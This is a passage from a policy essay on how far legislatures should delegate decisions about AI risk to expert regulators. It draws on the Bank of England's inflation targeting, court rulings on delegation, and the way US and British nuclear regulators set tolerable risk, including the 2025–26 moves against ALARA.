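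Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November under stricter conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

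Neither letter alleges that Clifford misused his position, and the order of events does not prove that Onwurah caused his resignation. But officials had already accepted the arrangement when an elected legislator challenged it, within two days of learning about the job. This supports Tucker's demand for strong legislative committees. It also counts against insulating a regulator too much, because the head of a body with no reason to fear parliament could have ignored the letter.

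Recusal works better for narrow tasks than for broad ones. Suppose four of a regulator's seven board members each have ties to a different developer. When the board reviews the security of one of those developers, one member steps aside and six decide. When it sets a rule for all developers, all four should step aside, leaving three to make the most important decision. The board would then have to choose between keeping members with conflicts of interest and losing their expertise.

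Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would make experts harder to recruit. A legislature could forbid the regulator's members to own shares in AI companies or to join one within two years of leaving. But an expert who could earn €1 million a year at a developer and €200,000 elsewhere would lose €1.6 million by waiting, so many would never apply. The regulator could compensate them, or recruit from universities and other safety professions and train people itself. Either would cost money, though probably little compared with the harm a captured regulator could do. The legislature should also fund independent testers, because the community of outside experts that Tucker wants cannot check much if its members depend on developers for money and access.

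### Compared with what

Few institutions would pass all of Tucker's tests and rules. Van ’t Klooster counts between 17 and more than 40 separate conditions, depending on how one divides them, and finds it implausible that failing just one makes delegation wrong. He suggests that meeting them all is sufficient but not necessary for delegation to be permissible. Money and Banking takes a similar approach to the Federal Reserve, which falls short of several tests. The article recommends reforms but still finds the case for the Fed's independence compelling.

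Defenders of an AI regulator can use the same argument. If nobody delegates the decision about a dangerous model, a voluntary system leaves it to the company that wants to sell the model. The company faces the same value choices as a regulator would, but without a mandate from the legislature or any duty to give reasons to the public. In her letter, Onwurah asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. Even a flawed regulator would do better than voluntary commitments on most of Tucker's tests.

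The comparison with a legislature is closer. Elected representatives have the right to make value choices, but they cannot test models and have little time for detail. Hughes quotes James Landis, an early scholar of American regulation, who wrote in 1938 that it is easier to work through a mass of detail in a quiet conference room than in a legislative chamber. This is a good reason to have experts prepare a decision but a weaker reason to let them make it, since a legislature can vote on a proposal that experts have drafted and explained in public.

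Defenders of delegation should therefore compare a regulator with a well-advised legislature as well as an ignorant one. The well-advised legislature is probably better at deciding what may be built, because those decisions involve large value choices. The regulator has an advantage in judging finished models, because it can hold to a rule when a waiver becomes popular. If neither is clearly better, van ’t Klooster's default keeps the decision with elected government unless there is a good argument for moving it.

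Downey argues that central banks have come to shape what legislatures can do and even what they can imagine doing, a drawback that is easy to miss in such comparisons. If an AI regulator had the same effect, legislators might stop learning about AI, and a well-advised legislature would no longer be an alternative to the regulator. Regular renewal of the regulator's charter would give legislators a reason to keep learning.

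Other institutions can make up for some of a regulator's weaknesses. Fjørtoft argues that no single institution has to satisfy everything democracy demands, as long as the system as a whole does. But he warns about expanding one part without the others, as the European Union did when it gave its border agency, Frontex, much more power while its asylum policy remained weak. The EU then could not meet the responsibilities that come with a strong border force. A country could make the same mistake with AI by creating a powerful body to approve models without giving anyone the means to withdraw a dangerous one or compensate its victims.

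## Leaving risk tolerance to politics and instruments to experts

A legislature can get expert help with AI without handing over whole decisions. Under a common compromise, elected politicians choose the ends and experts choose the means. For AI, politicians would set the risk tolerance, which is how much expected or possible harm society accepts in return for a benefit. Experts would then choose instruments, such as tests, limits and licence conditions, to keep the risk within that tolerance.

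Parliament might decide, for example, that the chance of an AI disaster killing more than 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and leave a regulator to work out what developers must do. If the two jobs can be separated like this, the regulator makes no big choices about society's values, and one of Tucker's main reasons for keeping such decisions away from experts no longer applies.

### Christiano's division of labour

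The best-known philosophical version of this compromise is Thomas Christiano's. As *values only voting* (2017) summarises his view, citizens define society's aims, and legislators devise and carry out the means. Christiano thinks the typical citizen is competent to deliberate about aims, but would have to become an expert in sociology, economics and political science to know the best means. He admits that citizens know too little to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist.

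The division also has to respect equality. In *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State* (2015), Christiano grounds democracy in public equality, roughly the idea that people must be able to see that society treats them as equals. Nobody has a better claim than anyone else to set society's aims, so everyone gets an equal say in them. Some people know more than others about whether a policy will work. Relying on them makes nobody else inferior and leaves citizens in charge, as long as these experts serve the aims that citizens chose.

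A taxi passenger can see whether the car has reached the airport, but citizens who know too little to choose the means of a policy may also be unable to tell whether officials chose them well, or honestly. They have little reason to find out, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance, and Christiano (2019) discusses it in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* before turning to the division of labour.

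Part of his answer, in the earlier article *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), is that people's knowledge overlaps. A legislator does not need to understand a scientist's paper if an adviser does, and a journalist may understand the adviser well enough to explain the dispute to voters. AI policy adds a step to the simple version of his scheme, because legislators would leave the choice of means to a regulator. The arrangement can still work, but it needs intermediaries who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them.

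### The Bank of England since 1997

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer made the same distinction for central banks in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). A bank has goal independence if it chooses its own objective, and instrument independence if it decides how to reach an objective. They recommended giving central banks only instrument independence.

Britain adopted this model in May 1997. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, an elected politician, sets an inflation target, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England sets the interest rate. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to restate the target at least once a year and lay it before Parliament. The target was 2.5 per cent at first. In 2003 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, changed it to 2 per cent on a different price index. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must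 write the Chancellor an open letter explaining why and what the committee will do about it.

The division is less clear at the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve, which were given vague goals and so had a share in deciding what to aim for. The European Union's treaties make price stability the European Central Bank's main goal but do not define it, so the bank chose its own figure. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and in 2012 the Fed itself announced that it would aim for 2 per cent inflation.

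Even the British committee has to make some choices about ends. Suppose a jump in oil prices pushes up inflation, and committee members judge each policy by

*loss = (inflation − target)² + w × (unemployment − normal unemployment)²*,

where *w* is the weight they give to unemployment. Raising interest rates sharply would leave inflation 1 point above target and unemployment 2 points above normal, for a loss of 1 + 4*w*. Raising them gently would leave inflation 2 points too high and unemployment 1 point too high, for a loss of 4 + *w*. A member with a *w* of ½ prefers the sharp rise (3 against 4.5), and a member with a *w* of 2 prefers the gentle one (6 against 9). The Chancellor sets the target but no figure for *w*. Since 2013 the Chancellor's instructions have asked the committee to explain how it handles this trade-off, which brings the choice into the open but leaves it with the experts.

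The committee's instruments can also go beyond what politicians originally agreed to delegate. When the Bank began its bond purchases in 2009, the Chancellor authorised the scheme and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The Bank was right to go back to the politicians, because the purchases put public money at risk and favoured wealthy households.

The British arrangement works as well as it does because its goal is a single number that independent statisticians measure, and the committee can correct most mistakes by changing the interest rate. An AI regulator would have none of these advantages.

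### What three legal systems forbid

Courts have had to decide how fully a legislature must define a goal before it lets others choose the means. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress must give whoever receives the power an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test forbids Congress from delegating power without any real guidance, but the Court has rarely found a violation. It struck down delegations on this ground twice in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it applied the test again and upheld a telecommunications fund, with Justice Gorsuch and two others dissenting.

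The closest precedent for AI is *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a case about smog. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Ozone has no known level that is harmless to everyone, so any limit above zero allows some illness. A lower court objected that Congress had given the agency no way to decide how much harm was too much. The Supreme Court upheld the statute and said it had never required Congress to supply such a criterion, though Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more sweeping powers. American law therefore allows Congress to set the risk tolerance and leave only the instruments to experts, but does not require this, because Congress can leave the risk tolerance to the agency too.

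European Union law is stricter. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators may let the European Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and it can let the Parliament or the Council block the Commission's acts. The Commission can use this procedure to change the compute threshold in the AI Act.

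The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in 2012, when it annulled rules that let border guards on sea patrols coordinated by Frontex stop and search ships and take people to another country. The court held that such powers involve political choices and interfere with fundamental rights, so the legislature had to decide on them. By this reasoning, a choice of instrument can be essential too. An AI regulator that wanted to read users' private conversations to catch people planning attacks could not treat this as a technical detail.

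The German Constitutional Court faced the question most directly in its 1978 Kalkar ruling. A farmer had challenged the licence for a reactor near his home in Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The court held that only parliament could make the basic decision for or against nuclear energy, because it affected citizens' lives so deeply. A lower court had doubted that parliament ever made that decision for breeders, since the Atomic Energy Act dated from 1959, but the Constitutional Court found that the Act covered them. An AI statute would raise the same problem, because it is debatable whether a parliament that approved rules for chatbots has also approved a model that designs its own successors.

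The farmer also objected that the Act set no numerical safety limit. It required whatever precautions against damage were necessary "according to the state of science and technology". The court accepted this changing standard because a fixed rule would soon be out of date and might protect people less well. If scientists considered a precaution necessary and engineers could not yet provide it, the authorities had to refuse the licence. But the court did not demand absolute safety, because that would rule out almost every licence for any technology. Citizens had to live with risks so remote that people could disregard them as a matter of practical reason.

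With that last step, judges rather than parliament set a risk tolerance. Scientists can estimate how likely an accident is, but their estimate does not determine when to stop adding precautions. The court also held that parliament may have to reconsider its basic decision if unforeseen developments undermine it. This rule is useful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Whoever controls the instruments can sometimes block a goal that parliament has approved. Parliament had approved the reactor, but the government of North Rhine-Westphalia opposed it and withheld the operating licence. The federal government gave up the finished plant in 1991.

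### The missing risk tolerance in Britain

British courts would not stop Parliament from delegating whatever it liked, so in Britain the compromise depends on politicians being willing to state a goal. In November 2026 a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained that they had not. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions, to have the final say on what risks society should accept. It stresses that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, is not a regulator.

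The committee goes further than the compromise, because it gives the government the final say on safeguards as well as risks. Experts would advise on both decisions. This avoids the difficulty of separating ends from means, but it leaves ministers free to grant waivers for popular models.

A government can be accountable to Parliament without Parliament making the decision. The Chancellor sets the inflation target by letter, and ministers could set a risk tolerance in the same way. But bond traders would react within minutes if a Chancellor doubled the inflation target, while a minister who doubled the acceptable risk from AI might face no reaction, especially if the change were in a technical annex. Requiring a vote in Parliament would make such a change harder to hide.

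Others at Westminster would give experts more power. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator to "set policy" as well as monitor and enforce it. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, this regulator might have goal independence too. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Principles last longer than detailed rules, but the regulator has to decide what they mean in each case.

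The government had not chosen between these approaches by the autumn. In a letter of 23 September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, said senior officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

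On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI and proposed four principles (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They are control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and "AI for good", which means maximising the benefits while closing down the risks. Burnham called them the start of a conversation, and they are a reasonable start, but they do not specify how much risk is acceptable or what to do when a model's benefits and risks are both large.

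Politicians have an obvious reason to avoid setting a risk tolerance, since no minister wants to announce an acceptable number of deaths. A more respectable reason is the continuing disagreement, described in the MPs' briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

### Richardson's objection

The compromise assumes that people can decide what they want before they look for ways to get it. The philosopher Henry Richardson challenges this assumption in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), arguing that people also reason about the ends themselves. They specify an end, making it more concrete before they act on it, and they reconcile it with other ends that may conflict.

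Suppose the taxi passenger asks to reach the airport quickly and cheaply, and the driver comes to a toll road that would save ten minutes for €8. Knowing the streets won't tell the driver whether to take it, because the passenger has never decided how much ten minutes are worth. A driver who takes the toll road without asking has chosen part of the passenger's goal.

Officials who are given a technical question often have to decide what a policy is for as well. *SNAP Exclusions and the Role of Citizen Participation in Policy-Making* (Hutler and Barnhill, 2021) examines proposals to stop recipients of SNAP, the American food-aid programme, from spending the aid on sugary drinks. The proposals raise questions for nutritionists, but they also require someone to decide whether the programme exists to relieve hunger, to improve diets or to let poor people shop like everyone else.

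In his later work, Richardson worries that officials who make such decisions have more power over public ends than other citizens do, which would be unfair even if they decided well. This worry is a direct challenge to Christiano's scheme, which gives citizens an equal say over aims.

The word "safe" has already caused this problem in court. American law required the workplace-safety agency to issue standards that were reasonably necessary for "safe or healthful" employment, and the agency cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court overturned the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" does not mean risk-free, and that the agency first had to show a significant risk. For example, he called a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly insignificant and thought a reasonable person might well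 consider one in a thousand significant. Congress had not indicated where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought Congress had unlawfully left that hard choice to the agency.

"Control", the first of Burnham's principles, is more specific than "safe". He said people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. But a company that uses thousands of AI agents could have people approve each important action, or let the agents work and stop them when an alarm goes off. The first method is slower, and the second lets more damage happen before anyone reacts. Legislators may have no view on which is better until engineers show them how much delay or damage to expect from each, so they could not have put the answer in the original mandate.

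A more precise mandate would seem to solve the problem, but for AI it creates another one.

| Mandate | What the experts still decide | Whether outsiders can check success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safe. | Which harms matter, to whom, and how much is too much | No, because people can disagree about what success means |
| Keep the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills over 1,000 people below 1 in 10,000. | How to estimate the chance and how to reduce it | Not from experience |
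| Block any model that passes a named test of help with biological weapons. | How to run the test | Yes, if they can see the results, but the test may miss the real danger |

The second mandate is the nearest equivalent to an inflation target. Observers would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to confirm from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 10,000. Nuclear regulators also work with chances too small to observe, but they can calculate them partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways a frontier model might cause a disaster.

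The third mandate is easy to check because it specifies an instrument. In the Bank of England model, by contrast, politicians can let the Bank choose the instrument because they can measure whether it meets its goal. If Parliament wants an AI mandate that outsiders can enforce, it has to help choose the tests, which the compromise would leave to experts.

The choice of instrument also affects goals that the mandate does not cover. Suppose a regulator could keep the risk within the limit either by forbidding companies to publish the weights of powerful models or by making every user prove their identity. The first would hurt researchers and small firms that rely on free models, and the second would hurt people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Both satisfy the risk tolerance, so the regulator cannot use it to choose between them.

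Richardson's objection is right about how mandates work, but it does not show that the compromise is useless. The Bank of England's committee still chooses how much weight to give unemployment, yet it has much less freedom than it would without a target. In *Democratic Autonomy*, Richardson also keeps a role for agencies and looks for ways to reconcile them with rule by the people. He wants citizens to reach compromises through fair deliberation rather than rely on methods such as cost-benefit analysis. A published cost-benefit calculation at least gives critics a figure to challenge, but elected representatives should choose the value it puts on a life or on privacy.

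### What a statement of AI risk tolerance would contain

If experts will inevitably specify part of the end, Parliament should settle the largest choices first and review the others as they come up. A usable statement of risk tolerance would cover at least seven matters:

1. Which harms count, and to whom. Parliament would have to decide, for example, whether deaths abroad count as much as deaths at home.
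2. A limit and its unit. If each of 40 models may carry a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster, the chance from all of them together is about 1 in 250. A limit per model therefore allows the total to grow with the industry.
3. What benefits can justify. The regulator might accept more risk from a model that speeds up medical research, but only up to a ceiling that no benefit can lift.
4. What to do when evidence is missing. Either the developer must show that the risk is within the limit, or the regulator must show that it is not.
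5. Which instruments need separate approval, such as monitoring private conversations.
6. Who may override the regulator, and by what procedure.
7. When the statement expires, and what new developments would force an earlier review.

The limit could only guide the regulator's judgement, since nobody could directly verify that a model met it. It would still be useful, because a regulator that had to keep the chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000 could not defend approving a model whose risk its own experts put at 1 in 100.

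The Bank of England Act offers a precedent for letting ministers override an expert body. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury may give the Bank orders on monetary policy, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. The same rule would be too loose for AI, because 28 days is long enough for a developer to release a model's weights, which nobody could then recall. Ministers could safely have the power to tighten a limit at once and seek approval later, but they should need Parliament's approval before loosening one.

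The regulator would then turn the statement into tests and publish the value choices it made in doing so. Parliament could have, say, two months to reject them, much as the European Parliament can block the Commission's delegated acts. To spare legislators unnecessary detail, the regulator could report only those choices where another reasonable reading of the statement would have changed whether a model passed. For example, if it read "disaster" to exclude a long power cut, and a model passed only because of that reading, it should tell Parliament.

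If Parliament still refused to name a limit, the regulator could propose one itself, as the Federal Reserve did with its inflation target, and apply it provisionally. But legislators' silence would be weak evidence of consent, since they may be silent only to avoid blame. So the limit could lapse after a year unless Parliament voted for it. The law would then have to bar new releases above the existing level of risk until Parliament acted, because otherwise developers would gain from the delay.

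## How nuclear safety regulators decide what risk is acceptable

Legislatures in the United States and Britain never set an acceptable level of nuclear risk, and regulators eventually chose and published one themselves, expressed in deaths per year. Since 2025 both governments have pushed for faster approvals, and the American president has told his regulator that it is too cautious. Nuclear safety therefore shows how experts come to make such a choice and what happens when politicians want a say in it again.

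### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. It left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission and later to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh that the NRC published in 2025.

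For two decades regulators applied the standard without estimating how likely an accident was, because nobody had a method for doing so until 1975. They imagined serious accidents, required engineers to design against them, and demanded extra barriers, such as containment buildings, in case they had overlooked something. This approach did not require anyone to say how much danger remained.

The NRC still presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it follows the regulations, though it can demand more when it discovers a new hazard. In 1990 the commissioners decided that they did not need a general definition of adequate protection. Such an open standard can be lawful, as the German court held in the Kalkar case, and it lets regulators keep up with engineering. But neither the statute nor a plant's licence states how much risk the government has accepted on citizens' behalf.

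### The Safety Goals and their arithmetic

The NRC comes closest to defining acceptable risk in a policy statement it adopted in August 1986. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission had told the NRC to explain its approach to safety more clearly. The resulting Safety Goals begin with two qualitative aims. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

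The NRC then put numbers on "significant". For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

Roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the first goal works out at

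5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000,

or 5 in 10 million a year. About 2 in 1,000 die of cancer each year, so the second goal allows about 2 in a million.

Nobody could check these goals by counting deaths near power plants. Engineers instead work through the steps that would lead to a death. The reactor core must overheat and suffer severe damage, the containment must fail, and the release must kill somebody. The NRC's benchmark for the first step is less than 1 chance in 10,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, added that the containment should fail in no more than a tenth of such accidents. A plant exactly at both limits would still meet the goal for prompt deaths if a release gave the average neighbour a 1 in 20 chance of dying:

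1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 5/10,000,000.

The core-damage benchmark is less reassuring for a whole industry than for one plant. A country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the benchmark, could expect core damage about once a century.

The NRC also proposed that the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material should stay below 1 in a million per reactor-year. Its staff spent years trying to define "large" and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and once in a million years it has a release just big enough to kill one of them. Each resident's risk would be 1 in a billion a year, which is 1/500 of the limit set by the health goal. The commissioners dropped the attempt. If they had enforced the guideline, a technical definition would have made the country's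 limit on nuclear risk hundreds of times stricter without anyone having decided that it should be.

### Who chose 0.1 per cent

The advisory committee drew up the first set of trial goals in 1980. Nourbakhsh describes setting such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task", but the committee's members were reactor experts. They compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal-fired plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power, and a goal of fewer than 2. It also suggested that a plant should spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent an early death.

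Others proposed very different limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted to limit a neighbour's yearly risk of death to 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, which he considered similar to the risks people normally accept in daily life. These figures do not measure exactly the same thing as the NRC's goals, but the gap between them is too wide to explain by engineering and reflects disagreement about how safe a plant should be.

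The NRC consulted widely before it settled on the 0.1 per cent figure. In 1981 it held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published the figure for comment in February 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final one in 1986. The commissioners explained that the ratio was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern due to the plant's proximity". They added that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant, so they more or less conceded that they could have picked another number.

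Congress never voted on the figure, but elected politicians had some involvement. Members of Congress had asked the advisory committee about safety criteria in 1976, and the president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Legislators' silence is weak evidence of consent, though slightly stronger here than usual. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, Congress overturned the NRC's "Below Regulatory Concern" policies of 1986 and 1990, which would have treated some radiation as too weak to regulate. Congress could evidently reject an NRC policy on risk if it disliked it enough, and it left the Safety Goals alone. Still, few voters have heard of the Safety Goals, so their representatives had little reason to look closely at them.

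Defining the goals involved further value judgments. The NRC first planned to average the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, but later changed this to 10 miles. This made the goal stricter, because people farther from the plant face less risk and bring the average down. Both goals limit the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths, so the same reactor could meet them as easily beside a city as in a desert. Neither goal covers farmland that an accident makes unusable.

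The Safety Goals are legally only a policy, so no plant can lose its licence just for missing them. But in 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998). The staff judge new regulations against the goals and use them to decide whether to require improvements at existing plants. Once a plant offers adequate protection, the NRC can normally require a further improvement only if it would make the plant substantially safer and is worth the cost.

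### Sizewell B and tolerable risk

British regulators published the levels of risk they considered tolerable because a public inquiry told them to. The inquiry examined the state electricity company's plan to build a new type of reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, and ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, concluded that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He wanted the risk levels published so that experts, Parliament and the public could respond to them.

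The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then Britain's nuclear safety regulator, published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk if they are willing to live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

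| Yearly risk of death | What HSE used it for | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | About the most that such groups ordinarily accept in any British industry |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that anyone else should bear from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the limit for workers, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
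| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | The inquiry into a later plant, at Hinkley Point |
| 1 in a million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

Most of these figures describe risks that people already run. They are a reasonable place to start, but they cannot show what risks people ought to tolerate. A miner is paid for the danger and a driver gets to use the road, while someone who lives beside a reactor may get only the same electricity as everyone else. HSE acknowledged that people may view two equal risks differently, especially if they had no choice about one of them.

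A plant that stays within the limits has not yet done enough. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice they must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose 200 people near a plant each have a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, and a filter would halve it. Over 40 years the filter would prevent

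200 × 1/40,000 × 40 = 0.2 deaths.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the filter is worth £400,000. At a price of £1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British duty would still require the operator to buy it unless a cost of two and a half times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE expected operators to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit the closer a risk came to the limit, and to spend little or nothing on risks that were already tiny.

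Parliament had therefore voted for the duty, and HSE supplied the numbers. HSE acknowledged that experts alone should not make the final judgement about whether a risk is tolerable, and that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

HSE had asked politicians to judge the risk, but they were slow to do so. A minister told the House of Lords that the document was a contribution to public discussion and that a copy was in the Library of the House (Hansard 1988). When an MP asked the Energy Secretary, Cecil Parkinson, what he intended to do about it, he replied that the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, would consider the comments before forming its own view (also in Hansard).

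Members of the public had more influence at the inquiries than through Parliament. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted the annual risk to any neighbour of the new plant kept below 1 in 100,000. HSE refused to apply this limit to every industrial plant but adopted it as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. The Health and Safety Commission had also published all the comments on the first version. Barnes's challenge comes fairly close to what Pettit means by contestation, because an outsider obtained the regulator's reasons, disputed them and got a number changed. But Barnes led an official inquiry, and an ordinary resident would have found that much harder.

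### Political intervention in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the harm this does to the economy and national security. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and calls for quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. It also cuts the advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals to the minimum the law allows.

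Its most contentious instruction concerns low doses of radiation. Regulators generally assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, so half the dose brings half the risk and no dose is completely safe. This assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, supports the principle that operators must keep doses below the legal limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Trump wrote that the model lacks a sound scientific basis and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA.

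The following month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, although the law gave Hanson the same protection from removal as members of the Federal Trade Commission. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commissioner in Hanson's position can expect little help from the courts.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with what it calls a graded approach, in which operators would have to take particular steps as doses rise. For example, workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year would need training, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service (AIP). The legal limit for workers would remain 5 rem a year, but operators would no longer have to keep reducing doses below that limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy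 Department had already stopped using ALARA.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the limits for workers and the public are not changing and that the commission is only removing ambiguity. But Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the limits on doses from effluents, the radioactive gases and liquids that a plant releases. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also lists "higher public dose and effluent thresholds" among the changes. The public had until 31 August to comment. Under the executive order the NRC had to issue final rules by 23 November 2026, and this one could take effect in early 2027 if the commission adopts it, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing.

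The effect depends on whether doses rise towards the limit. HSE's figures from 1992 put a worker's yearly risk of death at about 1 in 20,000 for a dose of 0.1 rem and 1 in 4,000 for 0.5 rem. If risk rises in proportion to dose, a worker who received the full 5 rem every year would have a yearly risk of 1 in 400, two and a half times what HSE considered tolerable for any large group of workers. Few workers come near that dose, and Nieh expects no major changes at existing plants, but the proposal would remove operators' legal duty to keep doses down.

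The British government began with a review by its Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. The taskforce reported in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too complex and too risk-averse. It made 47 recommendations, including that a single commission take the main decisions. The taskforce could only advise, so ministers had to defend any change in Parliament and, where necessary, ask Parliament to pass new legislation.

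### Reclaiming a value choice or interfering with a technical one

The executive order mixes the two. The extent to which low doses of radiation cause cancer is a factual question, and winning an election doesn't make anyone better at answering it. The evidence is weak in either direction. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that below a few tenths of a rem, it is far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

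Trump's order nevertheless declares the model flawed before asking the NRC to reconsider it. This makes it harder to base any change on the best available science and to follow a process that keeps the public's trust, both of which *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* (Greenwald, 2026) argues for.

Elected leaders, however, have every right to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk that is already small. Even opponents of the order partly agree that ALARA goes beyond science. *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?*, from the campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls ALARA an "ethical construct" and notes that the law does not define "reasonably achievable", which leaves the regulated institutions room to interpret it themselves.

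Trump also makes a serious argument about safety in his order, which is that other energy sources carry risks too, such as pollution. The advisory committee reasoned similarly in 1980 when it compared nuclear power with coal. For example, if stricter rules stop a reactor that would cause 2 deaths, and a coal plant that causes 10 replaces it, the rules lead to 8 more deaths.

The order also has some basis in legislation. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to license reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power, but it did not tell the NRC to drop ALARA. The 2024 instruction has full political authorization, though "unnecessarily" is about as open to interpretation as "adequate" was in 1954.

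The NRC's explanation does not clearly separate science from values. In its proposal, the NRC argues that ALARA rests on the linear model's estimates for very low doses, where the model may lead to too much caution. Yet the dose limits it keeps are based on the same model, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). These positions could be consistent, since a model may work well near the limit and badly far below it. But ALARA also protects a worker who receives 3 rem a year, which is not a very low dose. For that worker, the case for dropping ALARA has to be that further protection costs too much or that the duty is too vague.

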